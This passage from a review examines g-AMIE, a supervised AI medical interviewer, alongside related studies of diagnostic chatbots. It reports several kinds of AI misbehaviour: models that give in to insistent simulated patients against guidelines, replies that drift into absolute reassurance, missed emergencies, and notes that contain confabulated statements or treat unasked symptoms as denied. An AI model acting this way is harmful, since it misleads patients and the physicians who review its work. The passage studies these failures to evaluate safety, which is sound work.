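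The same criteria penalise a partial answer that comes before a refusal. This would apply to a reply such as "It's probably nothing serious, but I can't give you a diagnosis", where the refusal comes too late to undo the reassurance. A check that looks mainly for named diseases could miss that reply.

### Can a question give away the diagnosis?

g-AMIE's differential diagnosis guides its later questions, so a patient may be able to reason backwards from a question to a suspicion, even if every sentence keeps to the rule.

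A question reveals more about what the interviewer suspects if the interviewer asks it selectively. Suppose an interviewer asks about night sweats in 60% of the cases where it suspects something serious and in 10% of the others (these numbers are invented). A patient who is asked has reason to multiply by six the odds that the interviewer suspects something serious, for example from 1 to 20 to 6 to 20. If the interviewer asks everyone about night sweats, the question reveals nothing about what it suspects.

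This creates some tension between the quality of the interview and the guardrail, because the questions that best separate one condition from another are often ones an interviewer would ask only if it suspected something. A fixed checklist like Symptio's reveals less about what the interviewer suspects, because every patient gets much the same questions. A compromise would be to ask all patients with stomach pain about bleeding and weight loss, and to tell them that everyone with stomach pain is asked these questions. Patients do not know how often an interviewer asks each question, so some will take a routine question as a sign of cancer, and no check on the interviewer's wording could prevent that harm.

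Summaries pose a similar problem, because the interviewer has to choose what to include. Near the end of Amy's interview, g-AMIE listed her weight loss, her feeling full quickly and her family history of gastric ulcers. She had mentioned each of these herself, but seeing them together might still suggest a diagnosis she had not thought of, especially if she typed the list into a search engine. A summary that repeated everything she had said would reveal less about the interviewer's thinking, but it would be long, and she would be less likely to check it carefully.

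g-AMIE went a little further when Amy mentioned the coffee grounds in her vomit. It replied that this "can be a sign of something significant". This is neither a question nor a summary of her answers. It interprets a symptom, though without naming a disease, and it reached her despite the guardrail agent. Vedadi and colleagues present the conversation as an example of g-AMIE keeping to its rule. That is defensible under the definition, which speaks of a specific diagnosis. But Amy learned that the interviewer thought her symptom might be serious, and she asked about cancer soon afterwards.

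The study was not designed to measure this. The actors filled in questionnaires about qualities such as empathy and politeness, but were not asked which illness they thought the interviewer suspected. Their answers to that question would have been of little use anyway, since they had studied the scenario in advance.

### Long conversations and insistent patients

A patient who is frightened or in pain may keep asking for advice after the first refusal. The closest published tests of such pressure use simulated patients and different rules from g-AMIE's, so they show whether models keep to a limit in general, but not g-AMIE's limit on individualised advice.

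*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models, acting as emergency doctors, for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user wants. Another model played patients who each asked for something that medical guidelines advise against: an opioid for three days of back pain, an antibiotic for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a migraine. The doctor model's instructions included the relevant guideline and told it to follow that guideline while being helpful and empathetic. The patient kept pressing the request over ten exchanges, using one of five approaches that real patients use, such as expressing fear, saying that a previous doctor always agreed, or citing a study.

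Over 1,425 conversations, the models gave in a little more than a third of the time, but the rate varied widely between models. Two never gave in, seven did so less than 10% of the time, and six did so more than half the time, including at least one that gave in every time. Models that were larger, newer or scored higher on medical exams did not consistently give in less often.

Success rates varied little with the patient's approach, from 35.1% to 39.3% across the five, but varied more with the request. Patients obtained the CT scan in 44.0% of conversations, the antibiotic in 37.9% and the opioid in 27.2%. Peng and colleagues describe the scan as the request with less visible harm. If that explains the difference, the guardrail may also be more likely to let through a word of reassurance or a suggestion about a test, because these usually look harmless too.

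These percentages come from a test in which the doctor models were supposed to advise the patient, so they don't estimate how often g-AMIE would give individualised advice. A good answer in the test explained why a scan was unnecessary and what to do instead, which would break g-AMIE's rule. g-AMIE's usual answer, that a physician will review the case, might have counted as a failure, since the scoring had a category for avoiding or deflecting the request.

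An explicit instruction in a prompt can hold up perfectly in one model and fail completely in another under the same pressure, and this finding carries over to other designs. It is a particular concern for those like the back-pain questionnaire agent, where one line of the prompt is the only restriction. A developer cannot assume that a model will obey that line because it is recent or knows a lot of medicine. The two models that never gave in show that a model can resist this pressure even when it is instructed to be empathetic.

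Peng and colleagues also had an easier judging task, because it is fairly obvious whether a doctor has agreed to order a scan. Three language models voted on whether the doctor had given in, and on 95 conversations two physicians agreed with them almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.957, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). It is much less obvious whether a remark about a blood pressure log is advice, so a pressure test of g-AMIE's rule would need several raters for each conversation.

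A model may also gradually stop keeping to a limit over a long conversation, even if no single message demands it. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 50 simulated patients discussed their mental health with three models for up to 20 turns. In one version of the test, each patient followed a script of slowly increasing distress, whatever the model replied. A language model acting as judge stopped the conversation once the model being tested crossed one of several boundaries, which happened after 9.21 turns on average.

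The most common breach was an absolute promise, such as telling the patient that they would definitely be fine. Direct medical advice was also listed as a breach, but it was not the main problem. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers already filter out obviously dangerous phrases, and that the remaining risk comes from replies meant to comfort people.

The evidence is limited. The conversations were about emotional support, the models did not have g-AMIE's rule, and the same model, GPT-5.2, wrote the patient profiles, played the patients and judged the replies. The researchers did check the logs for a random sample of 20 patients by hand. Even so, the kind of failure they found is relevant to history-taking. Telling a patient "You will be fine" implies that nothing serious is wrong, which is a conclusion about their health even though it does not name a diagnosis. The patient actors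 rated g-AMIE highly for empathy, and a system that often expresses sympathy has many opportunities to offer too much reassurance.

g-AMIE invites questions at the end, when the conversation is already long, which could make this worse. The guardrail agent can stop false reassurance only if it counts reassurance as a diagnosis, and the definition in its prompt mentions only specific ones.

Vedadi and colleagues did not report how g-AMIE performs with the guardrail agent switched off, or when actors keep pressing for advice over ten exchanges. In the g-AMIE transcript they printed in full, Amy asks about further tests and about cancer, and accepts each refusal immediately.

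## What happens when the patient needs urgent help during the interview?

Amy accepted g-AMIE's refusals politely, but she had just described a possible emergency. Vomit that looks like coffee grounds can contain blood darkened by stomach acid, which suggests bleeding from an ulcer or something else in the upper gut. Such bleeding often stops without treatment, but sometimes it starts again and becomes dangerous within hours, and a single line of chat does not show which will happen.

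### The end of Amy's interview

Amy raised the symptom herself, after g-AMIE had summarised her answers. She wrote that it hadn't asked about something that really concerned her. Both times she vomited, she had seen what looked like coffee grounds, and she had wondered whether it was something she ate.

g-AMIE told her that this could be significant and that it had added the detail to her information, then asked if she had other questions. It asked nothing further about the bleeding.

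More questions would have helped. When the same character talked to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, the clinician asked directly about blood in her stool or vomit. Amy then mentioned the coffee grounds and also reported black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. The clinician asked about dizziness, and she said she felt drained most of the time. She also reported a pulse of 78 and a blood pressure of 128/82, both normal, which makes heavy recent blood loss less likely. None of these extra findings appear in g-AMIE's summary or its written analysis of the case.

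But the clinician, who knew more, ended the chat in much the same way. She told Amy that she needed a few more tests, asked two more questions and thanked her. Neither interviewer told Amy what to do if she vomited blood that night. Both were working under the same rule, which probably explains the omission better than any weakness in the software.

g-AMIE was more direct with the physician. Its analysis called the coffee grounds "a very strong indicator" of bleeding in the upper gut, and its plan made the camera examination urgent. The draft message to Amy covered the possible diagnoses, the examination, the medicine and her diet. The overseeing physician added that these recommendations assumed her symptoms were stable. If the vomiting came back before anyone had seen her, especially with blood, severe pain or fever, she should go to her local hospital instead of waiting for an appointment.

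The warning was sensible, and it would have been useful to Amy at the end of the chat. Instead, it could not help her until a physician had opened the case and she had opened the email. It also relied on her being stable, which g-AMIE had done little to check.

### Why a warning counts as advice

Vedadi and colleagues define individualised advice to include sending a patient to hospital, so g-AMIE is not allowed to tell anyone to go to an emergency department.

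Rewording the warning helps only a little. "Anyone whose vomit looks like coffee grounds should get medical help at once" mentions no particular patient, so it looks like general information. But Amy would see it because of what she had just typed, and would correctly take it as meant for her. The guardrail agent might let the sentence through or rewrite it into something harmless but useless. Vedadi and colleagues do not report whether the agent ever removed such a warning.

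A doctor answering the phone would weigh two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the patient has an emergency, *D* the harm of delay if she does, and *T* the harm of a needless trip if she doesn't. Sending her to hospital is the better choice when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *T*, or when *p* is greater than *T* / (*T* + *D*). If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless trip (an invented ratio), the doctor should send her whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

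If g-AMIE's rule is taken literally, the interviewer can't act on this calculation. Even if the chance of an emergency were 90%, the patient would have to wait for the physician. Waiting is reasonable for most diagnoses, because someone with an ordinary ulcer loses little by hearing about it the next day. It is much harder to defend for a patient who may be bleeding, since the harm can grow with every hour of delay.

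An exception for emergencies would solve this problem but create a smaller one. Once patients know that the interviewer warns people in danger, those who get no warning may assume they can safely wait. Its silence would then reassure them, and no check on its wording could catch that.

### Missed escalations in the study

Vedadi and colleagues measured escalation, but in a narrow sense. Independent physicians judged whether each plan correctly recommended moving the patient from text to a video or in-person consultation. One of the four possible ratings was for plans that could have caused harm by omitting a necessary escalation.

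All three groups rarely escalated a case needlessly, but several times failed to escalate one that needed it. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did slightly better on this than g-AMIE, which did better than the early-career physicians. In the case Vedadi and colleagues use to illustrate the clinician cockpit, the note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, and they acknowledge that this fell short of the expected standard.

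These ratings concern the plan written after the interview. Raters did not judge whether the interviewer should have stopped the chat and sent the patient for help, so a plan could earn full marks for recommending an urgent visit even though a real patient would not hear about it until the next day. The study also could not show the harm a delay would cause, because the patients were played by actors, whose condition could not worsen while they waited for an email.

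The overseeing physicians often added escalations when they edited the notes, at about the same rate for all three groups. But in interviews afterwards, they complained that they could only send the message or request a follow-up consultation. They wanted to phone the patient, book tests or even call an ambulance. Requesting a follow-up also meant sending a preset message that they could not edit, so a physician could not use that screen both to arrange to speak to Amy and to warn her about bleeding in the meantime.

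### How often models miss emergencies

An interviewer has to recognise emergencies to warn patients about them. The best-known test of this in 2026 looked at ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January. ChatGPT Health gives people advice, including how soon to see a doctor, so the test measured its judgement and not its ability to withhold advice.

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the study in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes it as the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. According to MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*, clinicians wrote 60 scenarios covering 21 specialties. The researchers ran each scenario under 16 conditions, varying factors such as the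 patient's demographics, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance or transport. They compared the resulting 960 recommendations with the consensus of three physicians.

ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy said the tool did well on textbook emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but struggled when the danger was less obvious.

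The 52% figure is less precise than 960 interactions might suggest, because only some of the 60 scenarios were emergencies and each appeared 16 times. If there were 15 emergencies (an invented number), consistently misjudging one more would raise the figure by almost seven percentage points. The researchers also tested a single product within weeks of its launch, so later versions may do better or worse. Even allowing for a wide margin of error, the product missed too many emergencies for anyone to rely on it alone.

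ChatGPT Health's explanations were sometimes better than its recommendations. In one scenario that Digital Health Insights (2026) describes, its explanation described the danger of a patient's symptoms of early respiratory failure, but it advised the patient to wait. This suggests that some of the failures came from choosing the wrong response to a danger sign rather than overlooking it. If so, a developer might do better to have the model only report danger signs and use ordinary program code to trigger a warning whenever certain signs are reported.

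ChatGPT Health also overestimated urgency, sending about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor. That mistake would matter little in g-AMIE's arrangement, where a doctor sees every case, but it would matter more if the software could send patients straight to an emergency department.

Written scenarios probably make the task easier than it is with real people. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses another study, in which researchers randomly assigned people to get advice either from a language model or from whatever else they would normally use. The model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice when it worked alone, but its accuracy fell sharply when users supplied the information. Some users left out details or misunderstood its first answer. The model also sometimes fixed on a single term or gave inconsistent answers to similar symptoms.

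Amy's interview shows that missing details can still be a problem for a system that asks questions, as g-AMIE does, although asking should make them less of one. A written scenario would probably have included the coffee grounds from the start, but they came up in the interview only because Amy chose to mention them at the end.

### Ways to get help to an urgent patient sooner

Developers could exempt a fixed emergency message from the rule. The software would check what the patient types for danger signs and, if it found one, display a warning that physicians had approved in advance. The model would not write the warning, so it could not add a diagnosis. TriageMD, the flowchart system, already sends some patients to an emergency department without waiting for a physician.

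The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients have an emergency, and that the software catches nine of them but also flags 5% of everyone else (these numbers are invented). About 50 people would get the warning without needing it, so only about one warning in seven would be right. Some of those 50 would spend an evening in an emergency department, and others might learn to ignore such messages.

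A service could avoid the detection problem by showing everyone the same list of danger signs before the interview, which would not be individualised advice. But people skim standard warnings, and the list would have to describe symptoms as patients see them. Amy thought the coffee grounds might be food, so she might not have noticed a warning about "vomiting blood".

Another option is to hand the conversation to a clinician as soon as a danger sign appears. Vedadi and colleagues mention Therabot, a mental-health chatbot whose conversations could pass to human clinicians within minutes. In the invented example above, 59 handovers of ten minutes each would take about ten hours of clinicians' time per 1,000 interviews, while watching all 1,000 live, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 300 hours. But the handovers would come at unpredictable times, so a clinician would have to be available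 whenever the service was open. That clinician might also have little to do. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the live supervisors in Google's later clinic study never had to use their stop criteria.

A service could also set a deadline for the physician's review. A delay of 15 minutes, the limit at the French chat service Mo, might be acceptable for someone in Amy's condition, but probably not for someone having a stroke. A short deadline for every case would require physicians to be on duty at night and might encourage them to skim. Applying it only to urgent cases would be cheaper, but the software would again have to detect them. Urgent results should also be given by phone, because the patient might not check her email.

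Finally, a service can try to keep urgent cases out. Mo excludes high-risk conversations. Polaris, a system from Hippocratic AI, limits its patient-facing agents to relatively low-risk work, such as helping people keep to their medicines and following up after they leave hospital. A separate safety agent monitors the conversation. Exclusion is easy for the service, but the people it turns away still need help elsewhere. Exclusion also depends on what patients mention first. Amy opened with burning pain, nausea and two episodes of vomiting, which many screening forms would probably have let through.

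For Amy, the fixed message seems the best of these options. Her symptom is easy to list, the message works at any hour, and she might have been bleeding, so it would have been worth risking a needless trip to hospital. The message would help less with the subtler emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed. For those, a clinician who can ask more questions is worth the extra cost. Vedadi and colleagues did not test any of these additions with g-AMIE.

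### A worried patient without an answer

Most patients who ask about cancer are not in immediate danger, but they leave the interview without an answer. Amy had just learned that her symptom could be significant, so she could easily have taken g-AMIE's refusal to discuss cancer to mean that she had it.

The message she eventually received described cancer as a less likely possibility, which was milder than she might have feared. g-AMIE could have told her much the same during the chat, which would probably have relieved her. But if g-AMIE had been wrong, this false reassurance might have led her to put off the examination.

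It is hard to tell how much waiting for an answer troubles patients. The patient actors rated g-AMIE above both groups of clinicians for addressing their concerns and putting them at ease, which suggests that it was kind when it declined to answer. But the actors were not left worrying overnight, so their ratings cannot show how a frightened patient would feel afterwards.

A service could prevent some of the worry without giving a diagnosis. g-AMIE told Amy that her instructions would come "shortly". A service could instead give a specific time, say whether the doctor will write or phone, and offer a number to call if she feels worse. It could also confirm that her question about cancer will go to the doctor.

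A patient who gets no answer may also look for one elsewhere. Around 40 million US adults a day use OpenAI's tool for health advice, according to OpenAI figures cited by Digital Health. Amy could have typed the same symptoms into a consumer chatbot right after her interview with g-AMIE. The chatbot would probably have answered her question about cancer, but it might also have wrongly told her that she could wait.

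## How complete and accurate are the histories?

A physician who reviews an interview the next day depends on what the interview recorded. Amy's physician learned about the coffee grounds because Amy mentioned them, but didn't learn about her black stools because g-AMIE never asked about them directly. A history can go wrong because the interviewer doesn't ask, the patient gives a wrong or partial answer, or the note leaves the answer out.

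### Sixty years of computer interviews

Computers interviewed patients long before language models existed. Warner Slack, an American physician, and his colleagues pioneered the practice in 1966, according to *The Role of Health Kiosks in 2009*, a literature review. Some later systems also offered tentative diagnoses. By the 1990s, Britain's National Health Service was commissioning reviews and workshops on the idea, hoping for more efficient consultations and better records.

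Comparisons with doctors mostly favoured the computer. *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice* (Zakim, Braun and colleagues, 2008) summarises a 2003 review of 61 clinical tests. In 25 of the 28 tests that compared a computer's history with a doctor's, the computer's provided "more sensitive information". The phrase could mean that the programs detected more problems or that patients told them more about delicate subjects. Some of the comparisons only counted symptoms or questions, and a program can raise both counts by asking more. A paper checklist might also have improved the doctors' histories.

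Zakim and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison on patients admitted as emergencies to a hospital in Stuttgart. Their program followed decision trees with 8,018 nodes, using earlier answers to choose the next question and skip topics that didn't apply. For 45 patients, it recorded 160 problems that the doctors' records lacked, about 3.5 per patient. The doctors' records contained 13 problems that the program missed.

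Some of the 160 were clearly important. Ten patients had symptoms of heart failure that nobody had diagnosed, and 13 patients with diabetes had symptoms of low blood sugar. Others involved subjects that people may find awkward: five patients with erectile dysfunction, five whose answers suggested problem drinking and four with untreated depression. *Person-based design and evaluation of MIA, a digital medical interview assistant*, which describes a newer program for radiology departments, also lists sexual history and alcohol among the topics on which such tools help. The Stuttgart results could mean either that patients admit more to a machine or that doctors do not ask.

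The 160 also included a kidney cancer treated 20 years earlier that had not recurred, and gout that had caused no symptoms for a year. A busy doctor could reasonably leave these out of an emergency admission note. Zakim and colleagues argue that their program did more than list trivial symptoms, because its rules interpreted groups of answers together. But nobody questioned the patients again to confirm the findings. The doctors had also taken their histories first, which may have helped the patients remember more when they used the program. Zakim, who designed the program and holds a patent on its technology, extracted the computer's findings himself. These weaknesses probably inflate the gap, though they are unlikely to account for all of it.

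The program also accepted wrong answers. Three patients with diabetes answered "no" when asked whether they had diabetes, and two with coronary disease denied having chest pain on exertion. A doctor who doubted such an answer could have rephrased the question. *Performance of computerized self-reported medical history taking and HEAR score* cites a validation study of a later program with more than 17,000 decision nodes. That program's histories agreed closely with doctors' on risk factors such as high blood pressure and diabetes, but less closely on other items.

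Few of these systems became part of routine care. Zakim and colleagues call it a paradox that interest declined while computers became cheaper and easier to use. Patients don't seem to have been the obstacle, since 69% of those in Stuttgart thought the interview would help their treatment and only 3% said it took too much time. The reasons were probably practical. Someone had to write and maintain thousands of questions. Patients also had to choose their main complaint from menus, and several with chest pain chose "heart problems" or "breathing problems" before they reached the right entry. A language model removes most of this difficulty because patients can describe their problem in their own words, but the doctor still has another document to read.

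### Red-flag questions

Examiners had listed ten red-flag symptoms for each scenario in the g-AMIE study. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, compared with 51.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 40.0% for the early-career physicians. Independent raters also scored g-AMIE above both groups on every history-taking criterion, including the main complaint, symptoms elsewhere in the body, past illnesses, medicines, and family and social history.

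Vedadi and colleagues also had Gemini score the red flags under a strict rule that counted only specific questions, and the results were in line with the human ratings. Amy's two interviews show why specific questions matter. g-AMIE asked whether she had noticed any changes in her bowel movements, while the nurse practitioner or physician assistant asked about blood, and only the question about blood brought out the black stools.

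Even so, 100% coverage would be the wrong target. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't be expected to ask even most of the listed questions. The examiners wrote the lists to cover a broad range of possibilities, and set no minimum for a safe consultation. Once a patient's answers have made a diagnosis very unlikely, another question about it will rarely change the plan, but it still takes time and may cause worry.

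The score also gives all ten questions equal weight. An interviewer who asked Amy everything except whether she had vomited blood would get 90%, while one who asked about blood and five less important things would get 60%. A more useful score would weight each question by how likely the answer is to change the patient's care and how much harm missing it would cause.

Extending an interview also stops helping fairly soon. Tu and colleagues cut short the original AMIE's consultations and the physicians' at various points, then had AMIE produce a diagnosis from each fragment. In both sets, the first ten turns held the information needed for an accurate differential. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) similarly reports that more turns yielded more details about the present illness but not more accurate diagnoses. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test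 with simulated patients, extra turns mostly added low-yield questions.

g-AMIE's higher coverage therefore shows that it was thorough, but it is weaker evidence that it found the facts that mattered most. When Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with physicians who were free to diagnose, the two gathered about equally useful information. In the later study, the clinicians were working under a rule they had never practised, which may have hurt their interviews.

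In other tests, people have outperformed AI. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric encounters. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points above the strongest medical model, and the experts 37 points above it. The experts also scored higher for efficient, goal-directed interviewing, though the best models expressed more empathy. Psychiatry is a different task, and the study did not include g-AMIE, but the result is a reason not to generalise from g-AMIE's lead.

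### Errors and omissions in the notes

g-AMIE's notes were weakest in the Objective section, where both groups of clinicians did better. The actors had readings such as temperature, pulse and blood pressure to report, but g-AMIE often left the section empty. The template makes such a gap visible, but Amy's physician still had no pulse or blood pressure to help judge how urgent her bleeding was.

The empty sections also make the accuracy ratings harder to interpret. Raters could mark a section as not applicable, and Vedadi and colleagues attribute most of the "not applicable" ratings to empty Objective sections. Excluding these, fewer than 1% of the accuracy ratings for g-AMIE's notes were negative. That figure doesn't count a failure to ask for information, such as a temperature, as an inaccuracy.

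Vedadi and colleagues also looked for statements that the conversation didn't support. They report a confabulation rate of 12.5% for g-AMIE, which they describe as similar to the rate of misremembering among the physicians (21%) and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (14.3%). None of these percentages gives a whole number of the 60 consultations in each group (12.5% of 60 is 7.5), so they must be based on some other count. The gap between g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants is too small to mean much without that count.

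Confabulations were common, yet few accuracy ratings were negative. Vedadi and colleagues describe most of the confabulations as nuanced, and say it is generally hard to tell whether they would make an important difference to the diagnosis or the plan. Raters may have forgiven some of them in a long and otherwise correct section, and missed others.

In the paper's example of a potentially significant error, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so argued that cholecystitis (gallbladder inflammation) was less likely. Treating a missing symptom as one the patient denied does more harm than just omitting it.

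Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of cholecystitis are 1 to 2 before considering the pain's location, and that pain in this location occurs in 80% of patients with cholecystitis and 16% of those without it. Having pain there multiplies the odds by 5 (80/16), which raises the probability of cholecystitis from 33% to about 71%. If nobody knows whether the patient has pain there, the probability stays at 33%. But if the note treats that pain as absent, the odds are multiplied by 20/84 and the probability falls to about 11%. The reasoning would look sensible to a physician who read only the note, even though its premise was false.

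A check for unsupported statements would miss some omissions, including those in Amy's case, because they leave every sentence of the note true. The ibuprofen missing from her summary was also missing from the note. The analysis listed poor diet and past smoking as risk factors for an ulcer, but not ibuprofen. The draft message advised her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but did not mention ibuprofen.

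g-AMIE's notes were also much longer than the clinicians'. Length costs the software almost nothing, whereas clinicians learn to be brief to save time. Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between length and the raters' scores, and suggest that the longer notes may simply reflect a fuller interview. That is plausible, since g-AMIE covered more red flags. But they also cite evidence that shorter notes can contain more of the pertinent information. The Subjective section, which should hold the patient's story, scored lower for completeness and readability than g-AMIE's other sections, so its extra words did not always add useful facts.

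### Why patient actors make the task easier

In the g-AMIE study, each actor's screen showed the chat beside the details of the scenario, so the actor could look up the name of a medicine or the date a pain began. Actors can pretend to forget, and Amy did say that she couldn't remember how doctors had first diagnosed her acid reflux. But unlike real patients, actors don't forget by accident, confuse two medicines or fail to realise that they have diabetes.

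The best evidence on how ordinary people describe an illness to a language model comes from a randomised British study that UCSF CODEX discusses, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 1,298 adults medical scenarios to work through as if they were at home. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models. The rest used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

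When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. These participants chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

Some of this loss would not carry over to a system like g-AMIE. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. The rate fell from about 95% to about 69% because the models didn't get the facts they needed or misread what people told them. It fell further, to below 34.5%, because participants often failed to pick the right suggestion. With physician oversight, a doctor would make that choice, so the first fall is the better guide to how much a system like this would lose.

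Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later, whether prompted or not, in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the model correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

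These participants could choose what to tell the model, whereas g-AMIE works through a history and asks for what is missing. Bean and colleagues conclude that patient-facing systems will need to interview patients as skilfully as a doctor does, because patients may not know which symptoms are important. Newer models may also do better, though it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will carry over to conversations with real people. On the other hand, the participants were well and took their symptoms from a written scenario, while a person in pain has to describe their own without help.

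### Lost facts in simulated interviews

In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to ask for information. They turned 1,000 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. Each model started with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It could then question a simulated patient and request examinations or tests, for up to 50 turns. The patient answered briefly and volunteered nothing. For comparison, the same model also diagnosed each case with all the information provided at the start.

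All seven models scored 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points lower when they had to collect the facts themselves in the encounters than when they were given the complete case. GPT-6 Luna scored highest with the complete case, at 83.9%, but fell to 47.4% in the encounters. GLM 5.3 Flash fell from 79.7% to 54.4% and was the most accurate model in the encounters.

To find out whether poor questions or poor reasoning caused the loss, Ravenda and colleagues gave every model the transcripts of GLM 5.3 Flash's encounters. The three weakest models' scores rose from 22–26% to 45–48%, so poor questions had caused much of their loss. But every model still scored at least 9.9 points lower than it did with the complete case, so even GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, had missed useful evidence. Encounters that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than the others.

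The loss of accuracy would probably be smaller in a clinic than these figures suggest. The journal selects difficult and unusual cases, and the complete files included scans and biopsies that could almost settle the diagnosis. Part of the loss therefore came from not ordering the right test, which history-taking doesn't include. The study also didn't test doctors, who would presumably lose accuracy too if they started from a single sentence. The transcript experiment is the most relevant part for an interviewer like g-AMIE because it shows that better reasoning can't make up for facts that nobody asked about, and an overseeing physician who has only the transcript can't recover those facts either.

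The simulated patients in this test knew their history and reported it accurately, so the models missed information only when they didn't ask for it. In the British study, people also left out information themselves, and both problems could occur in a clinic.

Simulated patients are also a poor guide to how real people will fare. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model in place of the participants, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. How well they did in each scenario was also unrelated to how well people did. Results such as the Slovak prototype Symptio's 87% agreement with reference records therefore call for caution, because they came entirely from simulated cases. Patient actors are human, but like simulated patients they work from a complete set of facts.

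### Language, education and age

Some patients are harder to interview than others, and most of the recent evidence on this also comes from simulations. *MedRoundsQA* kept the medical facts the same and changed how the simulated patient spoke. Broken language reduced diagnostic accuracy substantially, accented or non-native phrasing reduced it somewhat less, and presenting the patient as a manual worker also lowered it. The patient's emotional state had only a modest effect. Tu and colleagues found that AMIE was also less accurate with simulated patients who had low English literacy. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) likewise reports a loss of accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own way, though a language model wrote the patients' accounts.

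If this holds for real patients, the people who find it hardest to explain themselves to a doctor would also get the least accurate interviews. They may be less able to correct the final summary too, because it is a dense block of text.

The language of the interview can also change which questions a model asks. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* tested the same models in Korean and English. In Korean, they asked about a wider range of symptoms and collected more of the facts that diagnostic guidelines call for. In English, they tended to ask repeatedly about one symptom, but their diagnoses were more accurate. A developer who tested only in English could therefore misjudge how complete the Korean histories would be.

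The Stuttgart study is still informative about age because its 98 patients were real and ranged from 18 to 89. Nearly half had never used a computer. After a nurse showed them how to use a mouse, all of them managed the program, and only one didn't finish, because of severe pain. About a quarter found some or most of the questions hard, and 74% of that group named the questions about medicines. A language model can explain such a question or accept "the small white pill" as a first answer, but it can't see the packet unless the patient sends a photograph.

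None of these studies compared spoken with typed interviews. Speaking might help patients who type slowly or read poorly, and they might mention more. But speech recognition can get the name of a medicine wrong, and the patient would then have to notice the mistake.

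## What does the overseeing physician do, and does the review catch errors?

A gap or mistake in the history does little harm if someone notices it before the patient acts on it. In the g-AMIE study, an overseeing physician who had never spoken to the patient had to notice these errors using a single screen, the clinician cockpit.

### The clinician cockpit

Vedadi and colleagues designed the cockpit with ten outpatient physicians from fields such as family medicine, paediatrics and emergency medicine. The physicians had from six to more than 30 years of experience. In hour-long video calls, a researcher asked each physician how they use notes and data to make decisions, then gave them 20 minutes to design a screen for checking an AI agent's work. The instructions compared the agent to a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) who texts a senior colleague before finishing a visit.

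All ten wanted the SOAP format because they had trained with it and could take in a case quickly. They also wanted the full conversation, to see how the software had reached its conclusions and which symptoms the patient had confirmed or denied, and they wanted to be able to change any part of the note. A designer then drafted the interface from these findings, as Stutz and Harris describe.

The finished screen shows the main complaint across the top, the transcript on the left, the four sections of the note in the middle and the messages to the patient on the right. Below the messages, the physician can either send the drafted diagnosis and plan, with any edits, or request a follow-up consultation.

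The software gathers the history, summarises it and proposes a diagnosis, a plan and a message. The physician checks the facts, edits the documents, decides what the patient hears and is accountable for the result. After the study, Vedadi and colleagues interviewed seven of the overseeing physicians, who generally liked this arrangement. They imagined g-AMIE as an "extension of themselves" that would take the history and leave them more time for assessment and treatment planning.

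g-AMIE also drafted the assessment and plan, so much of the overseeing physicians' work was checking finished reasoning. The physicians said they would always want to confirm certain red-flag symptoms and examination findings themselves. In the cockpit, they could do this only by requesting a follow-up.

### What the reviewers changed

The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of 60 cases (93.3%). They did the same for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and sent 48 of the early-career physicians' 60 messages (80%).

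A high acceptance rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers checked too little. The reviewers could also have accepted drafts because they disliked the alternative of requesting a follow-up, which sent the patient a fixed message. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers might have decided differently if they could have contacted the patient directly.

Across all three groups and all sections of the notes, the reviewers reported a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the time. The plan needed the most editing, and they reported such a reason for half of g-AMIE's plans. Besides adding escalations, they often added an important test.

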